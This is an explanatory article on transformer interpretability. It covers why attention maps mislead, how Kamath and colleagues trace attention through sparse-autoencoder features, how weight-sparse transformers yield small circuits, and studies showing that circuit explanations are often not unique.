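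The methods for tracing attention back to the input don't solve this problem. Attention rollout would give the first "Aunt" some credit, but only by treating its information as part of what the induction head copied. Gradient methods can miss it because an attention weight *α* close to 1 barely changes with its own score. The rate of change is *α*(1 − *α*), which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. Elhage and colleagues warn that when an induction head attends almost entirely to one token, gradient methods may therefore assign little importance to the token before it, even though that token determined where the head attended.

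### Tracing attention through features

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated why a head attends where it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Earlier work at Anthropic had traced how information moves through such a model while treating its attention weights as fixed. Its explanation of the "Aunt Sally" text was, in effect, that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

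The method breaks each hidden state into features. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that is active on only a small share of texts, and researchers label it by looking at those texts. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few active features. The score between two positions then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

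$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{a}\sum_{b} u_a\, w_b\, \left(f_a^{T}\, W_Q^{T}W_K\, f_b\right)$$

Feature *f<sub>a</sub>* has strength *u<sub>a</sub>* at the position that attends, and feature *f<sub>b</sub>* has strength *w<sub>b</sub>* at the position that receives the attention. Other terms cover constants and whatever the features don't capture. Sorting the feature pairs by size shows which ones raise or lower the score.

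In one case, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They found that two groups of heads compared the colour word with "banana" directly. They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

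| Heads | "yellow" with "banana" | "red" with "banana" | What they add at the colour word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | More attention | Less attention | Features for a plausible property |
| Discordance heads | Less attention | More attention | Features for a mismatched statement |

In both versions of the question, the important attention runs from the colour word to "banana". The versions differ in which heads attend and what those heads add, so a map that averages over heads could show the same link whether the answer is "Yes" or "No".

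Kamath and colleagues then tested this explanation. They kept the question about yellow, but weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries only. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed to "No". This is much stronger evidence than an attention map, because the explanation predicted how a specific change would affect both the attention and the answer. The same heads also seem to check simple sums, such as whether 18 + 5 = 23.

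Induction was less tidy in Claude than in the two-layer models. The relevant heads gave high scores to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to alter 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they kept the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

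The method has several limits, most of which Kamath and colleagues state themselves:

- It explains a head's scores, while its attention weights also depend on competition between positions. A low score elsewhere can matter as much as a high score at the chosen position, and finding these cases still takes manual inspection.
- The autoencoder doesn't capture everything. In a multiple-choice question, the uncaptured part hid how the model had identified the correct answer.
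- The analysis of induction ignored the effect of token positions, which probably matters when a text contains several aunts.
- The labels describe what a head does on one prompt, and the same head may do something else on other texts.

Anthropic has since built a tool for the last of these problems. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive display for investigating individual heads.

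### Training models to have few connections

Another way to make a model easier to explain is to train it differently. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

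The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced each part of the model outside the circuit with that part's average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed it.

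The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later head uses the first neuron's activation as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark, whatever its type, and copies the type to the end of the string. An attention map would correctly highlight the opening mark in both cases, but it wouldn't show why the model chose one closing mark over the other.

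A more complicated circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head attends about equally to all tokens and so computes the average number of opening brackets per token. A later head checks whether this average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of 10 tokens but 0.02 in a text of 100, which is lower than the 0.1 for a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model did close long nested lists incorrectly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

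A correct prediction about new inputs is good evidence for the explanation, because nobody had selected the circuit to fit those errors. The shared failure suggests that ordinary models may count brackets in a similar way, but a different method could also fail on long lists. The explanation also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that together have more than 1,200 connections to the rest of the model.

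Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They examined only three tasks by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

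To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their hidden states. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results, from a four-layer model, show that the two models can share a usable signal, but not that the dense model's circuit is as small as the sparse model's.

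The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. Sparse models therefore seem easier to interpret largely because of how they were trained, and this advantage doesn't carry over to the transformers people use.

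### Several circuits for one behaviour

The main objection to circuit explanations is that they need not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found this by counting the alternatives in networks small enough to check every possibility, none of which were transformers. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute XOR, such as "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

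The study found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of simple logical operations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The study also started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. Both matched it perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and none of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation.

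These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so an explanation has very little behaviour to account for. Two circuits also count as different even if they differ by only one connection. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, at least for up to four functions. But the study still found 3,209 valid circuits on a harder task, in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

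*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also discusses a possible reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Predicting the failure on long lists would meet this standard. But prediction and control are not enough for someone who wants to know which steps the model took. Stricter tests could rule out some explanations, for instance by requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

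### Circuits in language models

Work from 2026 found the same problem in language models, though different circuits don't always mean different explanations. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, the pattern that induction heads complete. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and repeated each extraction three times.

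The circuits differed in their connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. Interchange interventions also indicated that the hidden states played the same role for rare and common tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method had picked different parts of one mechanism. As a check, they applied the same tests to small transformers that used two different rules and detected the difference.

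This answers the objection well for one simple task, but it may not for others. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in how researchers extract and test circuits, and reports that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits inflates their apparent accuracy, by up to 85 percentage points, because it keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those outside the circuit.

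Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied small groups of feed-forward neurons in three models with one to two billion parameters. Each question required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they have when the model answers only the first step. This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"), while changing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

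| Model | Questions where the full group changed the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Two separate subsets can be part of the same mechanism. Suppose "Scar" leads "Simba" by 3 points and each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. Any four neurons then reverse the answer, so the group can be split into three separate subsets that each reverse it, although all 12 neurons contribute in the same way. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects were roughly additive. Separate subsets were also more common when the model's original lead was small, as this account predicts, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for a small lead after seeing some of the results.

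Another of Yavuz's experiments is more worrying for explanations based on circuits. In a model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supplied a constant signal that the model needed and showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city. Yet the effect of setting them to zero would normally count as evidence that they help to recall the capital.

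The results also depend on the size of the parts that make up a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward layers stay similar across examples of a task but also overlap heavily with circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between its examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that even replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method that guarantees more stable results.
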